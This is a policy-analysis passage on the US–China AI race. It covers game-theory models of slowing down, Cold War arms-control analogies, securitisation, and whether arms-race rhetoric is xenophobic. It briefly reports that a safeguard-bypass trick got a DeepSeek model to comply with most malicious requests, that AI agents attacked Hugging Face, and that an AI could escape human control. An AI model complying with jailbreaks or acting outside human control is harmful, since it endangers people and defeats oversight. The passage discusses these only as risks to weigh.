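Gan also finds that some rules for slowing down could backfire. A monthly cap on risk, and a waiting period before a new model can help with research, both make the leading country's own AI less likely to cause a catastrophe. But if the follower keeps racing, they make a catastrophe somewhere in the world more likely. Both rules cause most of their delay late in development, when AI is most capable, so the follower can catch up at the most dangerous time. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a rule of this kind, so the result is a problem for his proposal. Both countries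 gain if they both pause and continue their safety research, but both racing is also a stable outcome.

Gan's figures are illustrative and assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a number taken from an example by the AI Futures Project. The warning about late delays still deserves attention, because it follows from when the rules take effect as well as from how large the danger is.

A large part of the race also has nothing to do with China. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan uses the same assumptions to study three competing companies. If they raced, they would take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. Under a common rule chosen in their joint interest, they would take 69 months. If one company slows by itself, its rivals slow only part of the way. Congress could deal with the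 rivalry between these companies without Beijing's agreement, though how far it could slow all three would still depend on how fast China was catching up.

### How bad a Chinese lead would be

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity measures how bad a rival's success would be compared with a disaster. The fourth premise, that a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks a slowdown reduces, is partly a claim about how high enmity is.

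How bad a Chinese victory would be can decide whether America should slow down. Suppose a slowdown lowers the chance of a disaster by *a* percentage points and raises the chance that China wins by *b*. With the same values as before (1 for success, 0 for a disaster, 1 − *e* for a rival's success), the slowdown is worth having if *a* is greater than *e* × *b*. If *a* is five and *b* is eight, America should slow down if a Chinese victory is half as bad as a disaster (*e* = 0.5), but not if it is equally bad (*e* = 1).

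Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that a Chinese lead in AI would be very bad. Dictators have always needed people to watch, censor and arrest others, and those people might disobey. AI could do much of this work. The paper cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and the monitoring of communications. It also says that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that new AI capabilities could reach its forces within weeks.

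The repression in Xinjiang is well documented, but it is better evidence of how the Chinese government uses AI than of what would happen if China led. The authorities built their surveillance system there years before today's frontier models existed. For surveillance at home, they could probably do nearly as much with a model seven months behind America's as with one slightly ahead, so slowing down or speeding up American development would make little difference to it.

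Cyberattacks are a better example because it matters who has a new ability first. According to Anthropic, early access to Mythos Preview let Firefox's developers fix more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Chinese hackers could have found those flaws before anyone fixed them. A Chinese lead of a few months would do real harm, though the harm would shrink as defenders caught up.

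In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, the US still leads. Chinese models are "only a few months behind US models", which is close to the gap in 2026, and China gains by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply abroad. The paper therefore argues mainly for a larger American lead. The fourth premise requires weighing a Chinese lead against the danger of building AI at full speed, and the paper never does this. Bauschard complains that Amodei asserts the harm more than he demonstrates it, and the same complaint applies to this paper.

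Anthropic also argues that Chinese companies are less careful, so a Chinese lead would make a disaster more likely. As of last year, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence about misuse but weaker evidence about loss of control, and the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. Anthropic itself accepts that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper testing.

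Critics of the fourth premise question how good an American victory would be. Rendall and colleagues point out that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in Washington as well as one in Beijing. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead to make AI safe, since it talks of dominance and has shown little concern about whether AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. If an American victory is worth less, the gap between it and a Chinese victory is smaller, and there is less reason to take risks to win.

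They add that a superintelligence outside human control would threaten everyone, whichever country built it. Amodei would agree, and that threat is why he wants to slow down. But hostility can lead officials to overlook the shared danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind a rival seemed unbearable.

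How long a Chinese lead would last probably matters most. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, writes in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues that the grander fears assume two things: that AI can speed up AI research, and that past some point the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. He finds it plausible that such a point exists. If it does, a lead of a few months at the right moment could become permanent, and e would be high. If rivals can steal or copy the leader's work, as they do now, the advantage would fade. The experience of 2026 supports a fading lead more than a permanent one, but AI systems had only begun to do a serious share of the research.

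Chinese officials can make the same calculation with the countries reversed. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, America is one to two years ahead, its "overwhelming AI advantage" deters aggression, and it gains leverage over Beijing on trade and other matters. When Mythos Preview came out, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". If Americans are right to fear a rival with such an advantage, the same fear seems reasonable in China.

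### Whether China is racing for the same prize

Both tables assume that China wants what America wants. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, arguing that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting world dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, conclude more cautiously that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". They note that China's public statements do not suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and that neither country has the secrecy and controls that surrounded the race for nuclear weapons.

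China's published plans mostly support them. In its 2017 plan, China sought leadership in AI as an industry and a field of research. The main targets in its AI+ plan of August 2025 were for use, with smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Anthropic considers the AI+ plan part of the same contest, because a country that adopts slightly weaker AI faster could still come out ahead. That may be true, but adoption is a separate contest, and slowing the development of frontier models would not forfeit it.

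China has also consistently pursued self-reliance. Beijing began its large programmes for domestic chipmaking years before America restricted chip sales, and it told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying Nvidia's H200 when Washington approved sales. A government that believed superintelligence was two years away and would decide the future of the world would surely have taken the chips. This is some of the best evidence about Chinese priorities, because Beijing made a sacrifice rather than just a statement.

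Some Chinese companies, however, say they aim to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the established technology companies that aim for superintelligence, and cite a statement by its chief executive, Eddie Wu, that AGI is now the company's primary objective. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. Chinese executives, like American ones, have commercial reasons to say such things, but the claim that nobody in China is trying to build general AI is no longer accurate.

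Some signs in 2026 suggest that the competition is intensifying. Anthropic reported in May that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from open models and keeping their best work to themselves. ByteDance's decision in July to give up distillation suggests that its founder wants to overtake the leaders, not just keep up with them. The Chinese authorities had already advised leading researchers not to travel to America. Each of these has an innocent explanation. For example, companies that earn little from free models have good reason to start charging. Together they make it harder to argue that China is uninterested in a race to superintelligence than it was when Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote. They fall well short of proving that the state is pursuing one, though published plans could not reveal a secret programme in any case.

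China's aims also matter less to the second premise than both sides tend to assume. Chinese companies will improve their models as fast as their chips allow, whether the government wants superintelligence or better factories, so the seven-month gap is the same either way. Motive later affects whether Beijing would pool the country's chips to exploit an American slowdown and whether it would accept a deal. A government that mainly wants prosperity and control at home gives up less by agreeing to limits at the frontier, and racing alone may well be worth less than 4 to it.

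### How belief in a race can create one

When one state takes steps to protect itself, another can feel threatened and respond in kind, which leaves both less safe. Scholars of international relations call this a *security dilemma*. It can arise whenever each side is unsure of what the other wants, even if neither wants domination.

The stag hunt shows how much the outcome can depend on what each side expects of the other. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 60% chance that America will hold back. Restraint is then worth 2.4 to them and racing 2.2, so they hold back. If a few speeches about winning lower their estimate to 40%, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so they race. American officials see this, conclude that they were right about China all along, and race too. Both countries now score 1 instead of 4, even though neither the technology nor what either country wants has changed.

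American statements and actions have given Beijing reason to worry. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to" AGI. Chinese observers also pay attention to companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that mastered the board game Go. That research found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to those of the United States more broadly. American companies now have military contracts, including awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, so officials in Beijing are unlikely to treat their progress as purely commercial.

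Suspicion has other causes too. China was trying to free itself from foreign chips before American officials talked much about an AI race, and it would probably compete hard whatever they said. America's conduct has also been less consistent than its rhetoric. Rendall and colleagues observe that a government determined to win at all costs would hardly have approved the H200 sales. Softer rhetoric alone might achieve little, because Chinese leaders can also see the chip controls.

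If the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance will not prevent a race, because China would race even if it were certain of American restraint. Preventing one would require changing the payoffs, for example through inspections that exposed cheating in time to respond. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that showing restraint can serve America's own interests, which is right in a stag hunt. Outsiders cannot be sure which game the two governments are playing, and the governments may not be either. But a small step, such as a delay of a few weeks, would give up little of America's lead, and Beijing's response would be better evidence of its intentions than more speculation about its plans.

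## What Cold War comparisons get right and wrong

People who argue about whether two hostile powers can both show restraint usually turn to the Cold War. Supporters of a race point out that the Soviet Union cheated on agreements, while critics point out that Americans overestimated the Soviet threat and spent heavily to meet it. Both things happened, so a comparison is useful only if it names a particular episode and AI resembles that episode in the way relevant to the argument.

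### Four comparisons

| Comparison | What it refers to | What people who use it usually want |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik moment | the Soviet launch of the first satellite in October 1957 | more public money for science and education |
| Manhattan Project | the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb by 1945 | a crash programme, led or funded by the government |
| missile gap | the mistaken American belief, around 1960, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles | more scepticism about claims that a rival is ahead |
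| arms race | two sides building weapons to match each other | either faster building or a treaty to limit it |

After Sputnik, Congress created NASA and paid for more science teaching. A country could make similar investments in AI while its frontier companies slowed down, so a "Sputnik moment" is a reason to invest but doesn't by itself rule out a slowdown. Calling the competition a war implies that more than investment is needed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement from the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025. In it, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, told the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

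Politicians have used the phrase "arms race" both to demand more spending and to call for limits on weapons, as well as to attack whoever was in office. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, traces the phrase to the late 19th century, when Britain and its European rivals competed to build warships.

### How common the language is

In two studies, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted how often the press describes AI as a competition. For the first, it searched more than 4,000 articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. The number of articles that described AI as a competition rose, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015. Most of them used the idea to explain events. The Americans who used it to press for change came mostly from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

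The second, much larger study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. A computer then looked for competition terms, such as "arms race", "rivalry" and "Sputnik", within 20 characters of the mention. It also looked for three other themes: killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush. Competition was the most common of the four, with 1,702 uses, but fewer than 3% of the AI articles contained any of them.

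The count also includes a good deal of ordinary business talk, since 509 of the 1,702 uses (30%) come from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. The study therefore does not support the idea that arms-race language filled the news in those years. Its data stop in 2020, before ChatGPT made AI a political subject, so it doesn't show how common the language is now. The number of articles may also be a poor measure of the language's influence, because a few Senate speeches may matter more than thousands of articles.

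*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) examines scholarship instead of journalism. It traces the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 Wired article and reviews 62 publications found by searching two academic databases for the phrase, along with selected policy documents. Writers who accept the phrase argue that AI has military as well as civilian uses, that it creates weaknesses throughout the economy, and that both countries' armed forces are investing in it. Critics argue that the phrase exaggerates Chinese abilities, helps technology companies avoid regulation, and causes harm, for instance by discouraging joint research, feeding anti-Asian prejudice and pressing other countries to choose sides.

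The review describes these arguments more than it tests them, and some of its evidence is out of date. To show that the threat is exaggerated, He and Heeks cite a count of 61 notable American AI models to China's 15. The more recent Stanford count is 50 to 30. They also cite an index of how ready governments are for AI, which ranked China 23rd in 2024. That ranking is weak evidence of China's position in AI, because Chinese companies build the second-best models.

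### Securitisation

Talk of an AI cold war comes largely from *securitisation*, He and Heeks conclude. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and other scholars in Copenhagen developed this idea in the 1990s to explain how an issue leaves ordinary politics. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, such as the nation. If the audience accepts this, the government can take exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency spending or trade restrictions, that it would otherwise have to bargain over.

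The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, warned in September 2026 that nothing else would matter if Beijing took the lead in AI, according to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026). Anyone who accepts that has no reason to weigh the dangers of developing AI too quickly, because those dangers are among the things that would not matter.

In American AI policy, the argument from competition with China often leads to an exemption rather than a new government power. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports, from American coverage, that House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety and that losing America's edge to China would be a national security threat. But the same reasoning can produce drastic controls. In June 2026 the American government told Anthropic to cut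 off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), an opinion piece in the state-run China Daily. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took the models offline everywhere.

Chinese officials also frame AI as a matter of national security. The day after Amodei published his September essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security", KPBS reported. One scholar in He and Heeks's review argues that the Chinese government has framed AI as a security issue to get local officials, companies and the public to work on it.

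People who want a slowdown also cite mortal danger to justify exceptional measures. Two Anthropic researchers warned in September that AI could lead to human extinction, and a law that let the government stop a training run would be exceptional by most standards. ChinAI complains that Anthropic's *2028* paper deploys a state of emergency "for its own purposes". That may be a fair description of the rhetoric, but the emergency could still be real. Securitisation explains why a claim of mortal danger tends to end a debate early, not whether the claim is true. Some of the dangers claimed during the Cold War were real, and others were not.

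### When Americans misjudged their rival

In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think the Soviet Union had about four, at a time when America already had dozens.

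The forecasters had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build, and politicians treated their estimates as predictions. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest estimates. Kennedy's government then built a large missile force even though the gap had vanished. Partly in response, the Soviet Union built up its own force, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

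An error of that size about China's AI models is unlikely today because CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it, which nobody in Washington could do with a Soviet missile. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the American lead at two to three months and CAISI has put it at eight, a serious disagreement but far smaller than 500 missiles against four. The risk of a similar error is greater for things that outsiders cannot test, such as secret military projects or how much computing power Beijing could pool. There, as in 1958, estimates of what China could do can easily turn into claims about what it is doing.

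The Manhattan Project also began as a race against a rival that turned out not to be competing. It suggests that a programme built to win a race may not slow down when the reason for racing disappears. Scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, which was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But in 1942 German officials decided against attempting a bomb on an industrial scale. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had strong evidence that Germany had no bomb, yet the American project continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was a rare exception in leaving the project over this.

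Americans have underestimated a rival as well. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one in August 1949, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project. The missile gap therefore doesn't prove that fears of China are inflated, because 1949 may be the better precedent. Both cases involved poor information, and the remedy now is to find out more about Chinese AI.

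### When the rival cheated or refused

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical support for the premise that no agreement could bind Beijing. In April 1972 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a convention that banned developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. Within about two years Moscow had set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as civilian drug research. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

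The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. Mistrust also contributed to the Soviet violations. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet agency Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, but President Nixon had ended their programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. For the same reason, the Soviet deception did America little military harm. A country that stopped frontier AI research while its rival continued in secret might suffer much more.

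Informal pauses can also end suddenly. America, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The pause held for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a long series of tests that it must have spent months preparing. The United States resumed testing, underground, about two weeks later. The damage from a broken pause depends on how soon the other side notices and how quickly it can restart. AI companies that kept their staff and chips could restart quickly.

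In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected outright an American proposal for an international body to control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. Under the plan, presented by Bernard Baruch, the American representative at the United Nations, America would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place, and no country could veto punishment for violations. Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, one common explanation for the failure is that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. Other explanations include excessive secrecy, domestic politics and the growing hostility of the time. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so he might have rejected a fairer offer too.

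Amodei's plan to widen America's lead first and negotiate afterwards could look to Chinese leaders like the sequence Baruch proposed, in which the country that is behind accepts limits while the leader keeps its advantage.

### What made the test ban work

In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, America, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. None of the three conducted such a test again.

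Each side could check the others without entering their territory. An explosion in the air releases radioactive debris that aircraft can collect over international waters, and distant instruments can detect its sound and shock waves. Small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so a ban on them would have needed inspectors on the ground. The Americans asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban.

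Three other things helped:

- Both superpowers could keep developing weapons by testing underground, so neither gave up much.
- Fallout was harming their own people, and parents in America had learned that radioactive strontium was getting into milk.
- In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere, which gave Moscow a sign of good faith before the final talks.

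The test ban treaty did not slow the arms race much. Testing moved underground and continued for decades, which suggests that a limit on one visible activity, such as very large training runs, might not slow AI as a whole. But the Soviet Union kept the test ban, even though it secretly broke the biological weapons convention. The most obvious difference is that it could hide a laboratory but not an explosion in the sky. Data centres are also hard to hide, but an outsider cannot see what their chips are doing, which is what present-day verification methods are meant to check.

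Equality does not seem to have been necessary either. America had several times as many nuclear warheads in 1963, but by then the Soviet Union could retaliate. In 1946 it had no bomb. Hatz cites a similar argument that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers felt vulnerable and saw an interest in keeping other countries from getting them. If that pattern holds for AI, a very large American lead might make China less willing to sign. A handful of cases cannot establish a rule, though, and we cannot know whether a better offer would have succeeded in 1946.

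### Where AI differs

AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than like a missile, which has one use. Most researchers in Hatz's review therefore avoid calling the whole competition an arms race, though they accept that there may be one in military AI. A treaty that limited missiles did not harm the rest of the economy, but limits on AI could delay new medicines and put companies out of business. Lewis adds that countries could tell who was ahead by counting battleships or missiles, but no single figure measures this for AI.

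Lewis goes too far when he writes that AI is a software tool "not easily made lethal" and that there is no point at which one country can deny it to another. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face did harm without a physical weapon, and China still cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines.

Private companies build frontier AI, mostly for private customers. During the Cold War, the government was the only buyer of missiles and could stop production by cancelling an order. AI companies would have commercial reasons to continue even if the US and Chinese governments lost interest in the race. But companies have to release their products to win customers, so rivals can regularly see what those products can do.

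The two countries' AI industries also depend on each other in a way that Soviet and American weapons makers never did. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese models probably would too, whereas a year's pause in American missile work would not have made Soviet missiles much worse. This is where the arms-race comparison is most misleading about a slowdown, because it encourages people to assume that one side's speed does not affect the other's.

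These ties are weakening. In a report carried by Fudan University, a professor at a Chinese university said he had moved back from abroad partly because Western countries were refusing visas to more of his Chinese doctoral students. Visits between American and Chinese scholars had become "tricky and sensitive". If the two research communities separate completely, the Cold War comparison will become more accurate.

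An AI system that escapes control could harm the country that built it, even if no government had decided to use it, whereas a missile in its silo is mainly a danger to the other side. AI is in this way more like open-air nuclear testing than like the missiles, and the risk gives each country a reason to be careful even if it doesn't trust the other. That reason is weaker than it was for the 1963 test ban, because scientists could measure strontium from the tests in milk, while experts still disagree about how likely a loss of control is.

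### Whether Beijing's charge is true

China's Foreign Ministry and state press both objected to Amodei's September essay, but in different terms. Asked about it on 14 September, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest. His reported answer did not mention the Cold War.

The phrase "Cold War playbook" came from an editorial published the day before in the Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper. The editorial called the essay part of a "silent AI Cold War", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). It objected to three of Amodei's proposals: stopping the sale of chips and chipmaking machines to China, acting against distillation, and protecting model weights from theft. China's Commerce Ministry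 also accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony". Stan presents this as a reply to Amodei, but KPBS describes it as a response to the American advisory on distillation, so it may not have been about the essay.

Beijing has accused Washington of a "cold war mentality" for years, usually over trade and technology restrictions. In June 2026, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* attacked Anthropic's policy paper as lobbying and noted that the company had advertised for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year. A charge that Beijing would make against almost any chip controls is not much evidence about these. But a claim can be useful to the Chinese government and still be true, and readers can check this one by comparing the editorial with the policy paper.

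The editorial is right that Amodei wants to hold China back. He wrote that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly", in a passage quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*. But the editorial is wrong to call this a hidden agenda, since he published it. The claim that he wants to exclude China from AI governance conflicts with his statement that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". Safety also seems to be more than a pretext, because Anthropic has since delayed its next model by six weeks, which did nothing to contain China. One of the three measures, protecting model weights from thieves, is something any company would do in peacetime.

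The editorial also warned that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI. That is plausible, because researchers who cannot talk to each other may repeat each other's mistakes, but the reported passages offer no evidence for it.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raised the more serious objection with KPBS, asking what cooperation would look like if Washington wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power. The Cold War suggests that cooperation and restrictions can coexist. America and its allies jointly restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries from 1949 until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Those controls were in force when Moscow signed the test ban in 1963 and the first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972. But the Soviet Union did not need American parts to build its bombs. Chinese companies get most of their computing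 power from American chip designs, so Beijing has a stronger reason to demand that any bargain over AI include chips.

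## The charge that the arms-race framing is xenophobic

Critics of the arms-race framing say that suspicion of China falls on people who look Chinese, whatever their citizenship or politics. They contrast this with the Cold War, when Americans hunted for communists among their own citizens but could not recognise one by face or surname. Some of these critics call the framing xenophobic. They may be referring to the speaker's motive, the images in the language or the harm that follows, and each requires different evidence.

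| Claim | Meaning | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| motive | people who talk about a race dislike or distrust Chinese people | remarks about Chinese people, or a harsher standard for China than for similar governments |
| imagery | the language repeats old pictures of an Asian menace, whatever the speaker intends | close resemblance between today's wording and older wording |
| harm | the framing leads others to mistreat people of Chinese origin | prosecutions, surveys and experiments |

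A speaker with no prejudice can use a phrase that does harm, and a bigot can give an accurate account of China's chips.

### Whether prejudice drives the speakers

Few of the critics accuse American AI executives of disliking Chinese people. Kerry McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril*, a long academic statement of the charge, is about language and power, and McInerney says she is not focusing on the racist beliefs of powerful individuals. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* calls the China threat a "performative manipulation" by executives and officials, which accuses them of cynicism but not necessarily of prejudice.

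In September 2026 ChinaTalk reported that some Chinese AI researchers were starting to think their American counterparts acted out of "nothing more than anti-Chinese ideology". Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Most of the online comments supported him.

ChinaTalk's writer thinks these researchers have misread the Americans. In the writer's view, Amodei sincerely believes that democracies should hold the most powerful technology, and Chinese analysts, who are used to looking for hidden plots, underestimate how many Americans mean what they say. When the writer explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese attendee at a conference in Seoul, the man could hardly believe that was the whole explanation.

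Amodei's published writing fits that reading. He worries about authoritarian governments in general, and has written that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by their government. His writing cannot prove what he privately feels, but nothing in it suggests hostility to Chinese people.

Some politicians have been less careful. McInerney quotes Donald Trump's remark that "almost every student" who comes to America from China "is a spy". This is a statement about people, and it is false of nearly all of them. It supports the claim about motive in Trump's case, but he was talking about students, not AI.

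Prejudice may also explain some of the public support for a hard line. *What Racial Bias Has to Do With War*, a working paper by Medenica and Ebner, reports that white Americans with racist beliefs are more likely to prefer aggressive military action to diplomacy or economic measures against countries whose people they see as nonwhite, especially China. The paper is about foreign policy in general, and it does not show that any particular supporter of chip controls is racist, since people can support the same policy for different reasons.

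### Old images in new language

"Yellow Peril" is an old Western name for the fear that Asian peoples would overrun the West. In America, that fear led to laws against Asian immigration. The Page Act of 1875 barred women from "any Oriental country" on the presumption that they were prostitutes (Lee 2022, *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*). The Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882 barred male labourers, and Congress did not repeal Chinese exclusion until 1943. McInerney argues that the central feature of the Yellow Peril idea is that it treats a government, an economy and a culture as one with a whole people, including those who live abroad.

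*Techno-orientalism* is the picture of Asians as technically gifted but inhuman. David Morley and Kevin Robins coined the word in 1995 to describe Western anxiety about Japan, whose carmakers and electronics companies had seemed about to overtake America's. In 1982, at the height of that anxiety, two white autoworkers in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, to death. They blamed him for the loss of American jobs to Japanese carmakers.

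*Clash of civilisations* comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued in 1993 that future conflicts would be mainly between cultures. McInerney finds the same idea in American writing about AI. In 2019 the journalist Craig Smith traced part of China's advantage in AI to Confucius, and wrote that Chinese citizens accept limits on their liberties "with a docility that surprises Western observers". In 2023 the American general Richard Moore suggested that the United States would use military AI more ethically than its rivals because "our society is a Judeo-Christian society".

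Such talk grew louder after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, objected that people were now describing the race as a battle for human progress that the Chinese must lose. Her main worry was that while Americans argued about East and West, they paid less attention to who oversees AI at home.

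The AI Now Institute also connects the arms-race framing with the Yellow Peril, while calling concern about the Chinese government's surveillance "urgent and necessary". In *China in Global Tech Discourse*, it adds that calls for "clean networks" without Chinese technology use hygiene as a metaphor for keeping the Chinese out. Common Dreams quotes the investor Peter Thiel describing China's technology industry as a "Borg-like thing" controlled by the Communist Party. The Borg are half-machine villains in *Star Trek* who share a single mind.

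These examples are not equally convincing. Smith's remark is a clear case, because it attributes the behaviour of a billion people to an ancient philosopher and a docile temperament. The explanation is also poor, since Taiwan shares the Confucian heritage and is a lively democracy. Thiel's comparison is close to the techno-orientalist picture, but he tied it to the Communist Party, and Americans often described Soviet society as a faceless mass too. Sankar's "war" is alarming but has nothing to do with race. McInerney also hears an echo of social Darwinism when the military analyst Paul Scharre compares AI competition to the evolution of competing species. This reading seems strained, because biologists use the same comparison for plants and insects.

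"Arms race" began as a phrase about European navies, and a sentence such as "China is seven months behind" doesn't portray anyone. The claim about imagery is therefore true of particular statements but doesn't show that the whole framing is xenophobic. No one has shown how common those statements are. McInerney collected her material in 2022 and 2023 by setting up daily news alerts, skimming the headlines and picking out the relevant articles, which is a reasonable way to find examples but cannot show what share of the coverage they make up.

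### The China Initiative

The best-known evidence of harm concerns the China Initiative, which the attorney general, Jeff Sessions, launched in November 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage. It covered technology and research in general, not AI specifically.

Prosecutors charged at least 150 people in 77 cases, according to an MIT Technology Review count cited in AAJA Voices' *It won't take long until it's my turn*. McInerney cites the same investigation's finding that 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. By December 2021, about three-quarters of the cases had not led to a conviction. That figure overstates how many failed, because some cases were still open.

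The programme also moved away from spying cases. Prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, often with breaking grant disclosure rules rather than stealing secrets. Former Justice Department officials told CBS News, in *Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out*, that the prosecutions were meant to deter academics from hiding research ties that China could exploit.

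One of the scientists was Gang Chen, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT and an American citizen. Officers handcuffed and jailed him, and he faced up to 20 years in prison. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped every charge. "For 371 days, my family and I went through a living hell," he said in a statement quoted in Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022). The Justice Department ended the programme the following month.

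The figure of 88% does not prove bias, because a programme against Chinese espionage will mostly investigate people with ties to China, most of whom are of Chinese origin. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a law review article that classified defendants by their names, found that people of Chinese descent made up 17% of those charged under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2009 and 52% afterwards. That rise does not prove bias either, because it could mean that Chinese theft increased, that prosecutors looked harder for it, or both.

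The collapsed cases are stronger evidence. Prosecutors charged a professor and withdrew every charge a year later, which suggests that they had treated ordinary contact with China as a sign of guilt. White scientists who worked with China faced charges too. But scientists of Chinese origin were far more likely to have such contacts, so a careless rule about contacts with China would mainly affect them even if no prosecutor was prejudiced.

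Supporters of the programme were right that the espionage was real. But prosecutors did not need a special initiative to catch Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who stole AI secrets. They first charged him in March 2024, two years after the programme ended.

Some members of Congress want the programme back. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a successor called the CCP Initiative, after the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not pass it. Naming the party instead of the country would not have changed which scientists have colleagues in China. In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those in sensitive technical fields, as The Diplomat's *Collateral Damage* (2025) reports.

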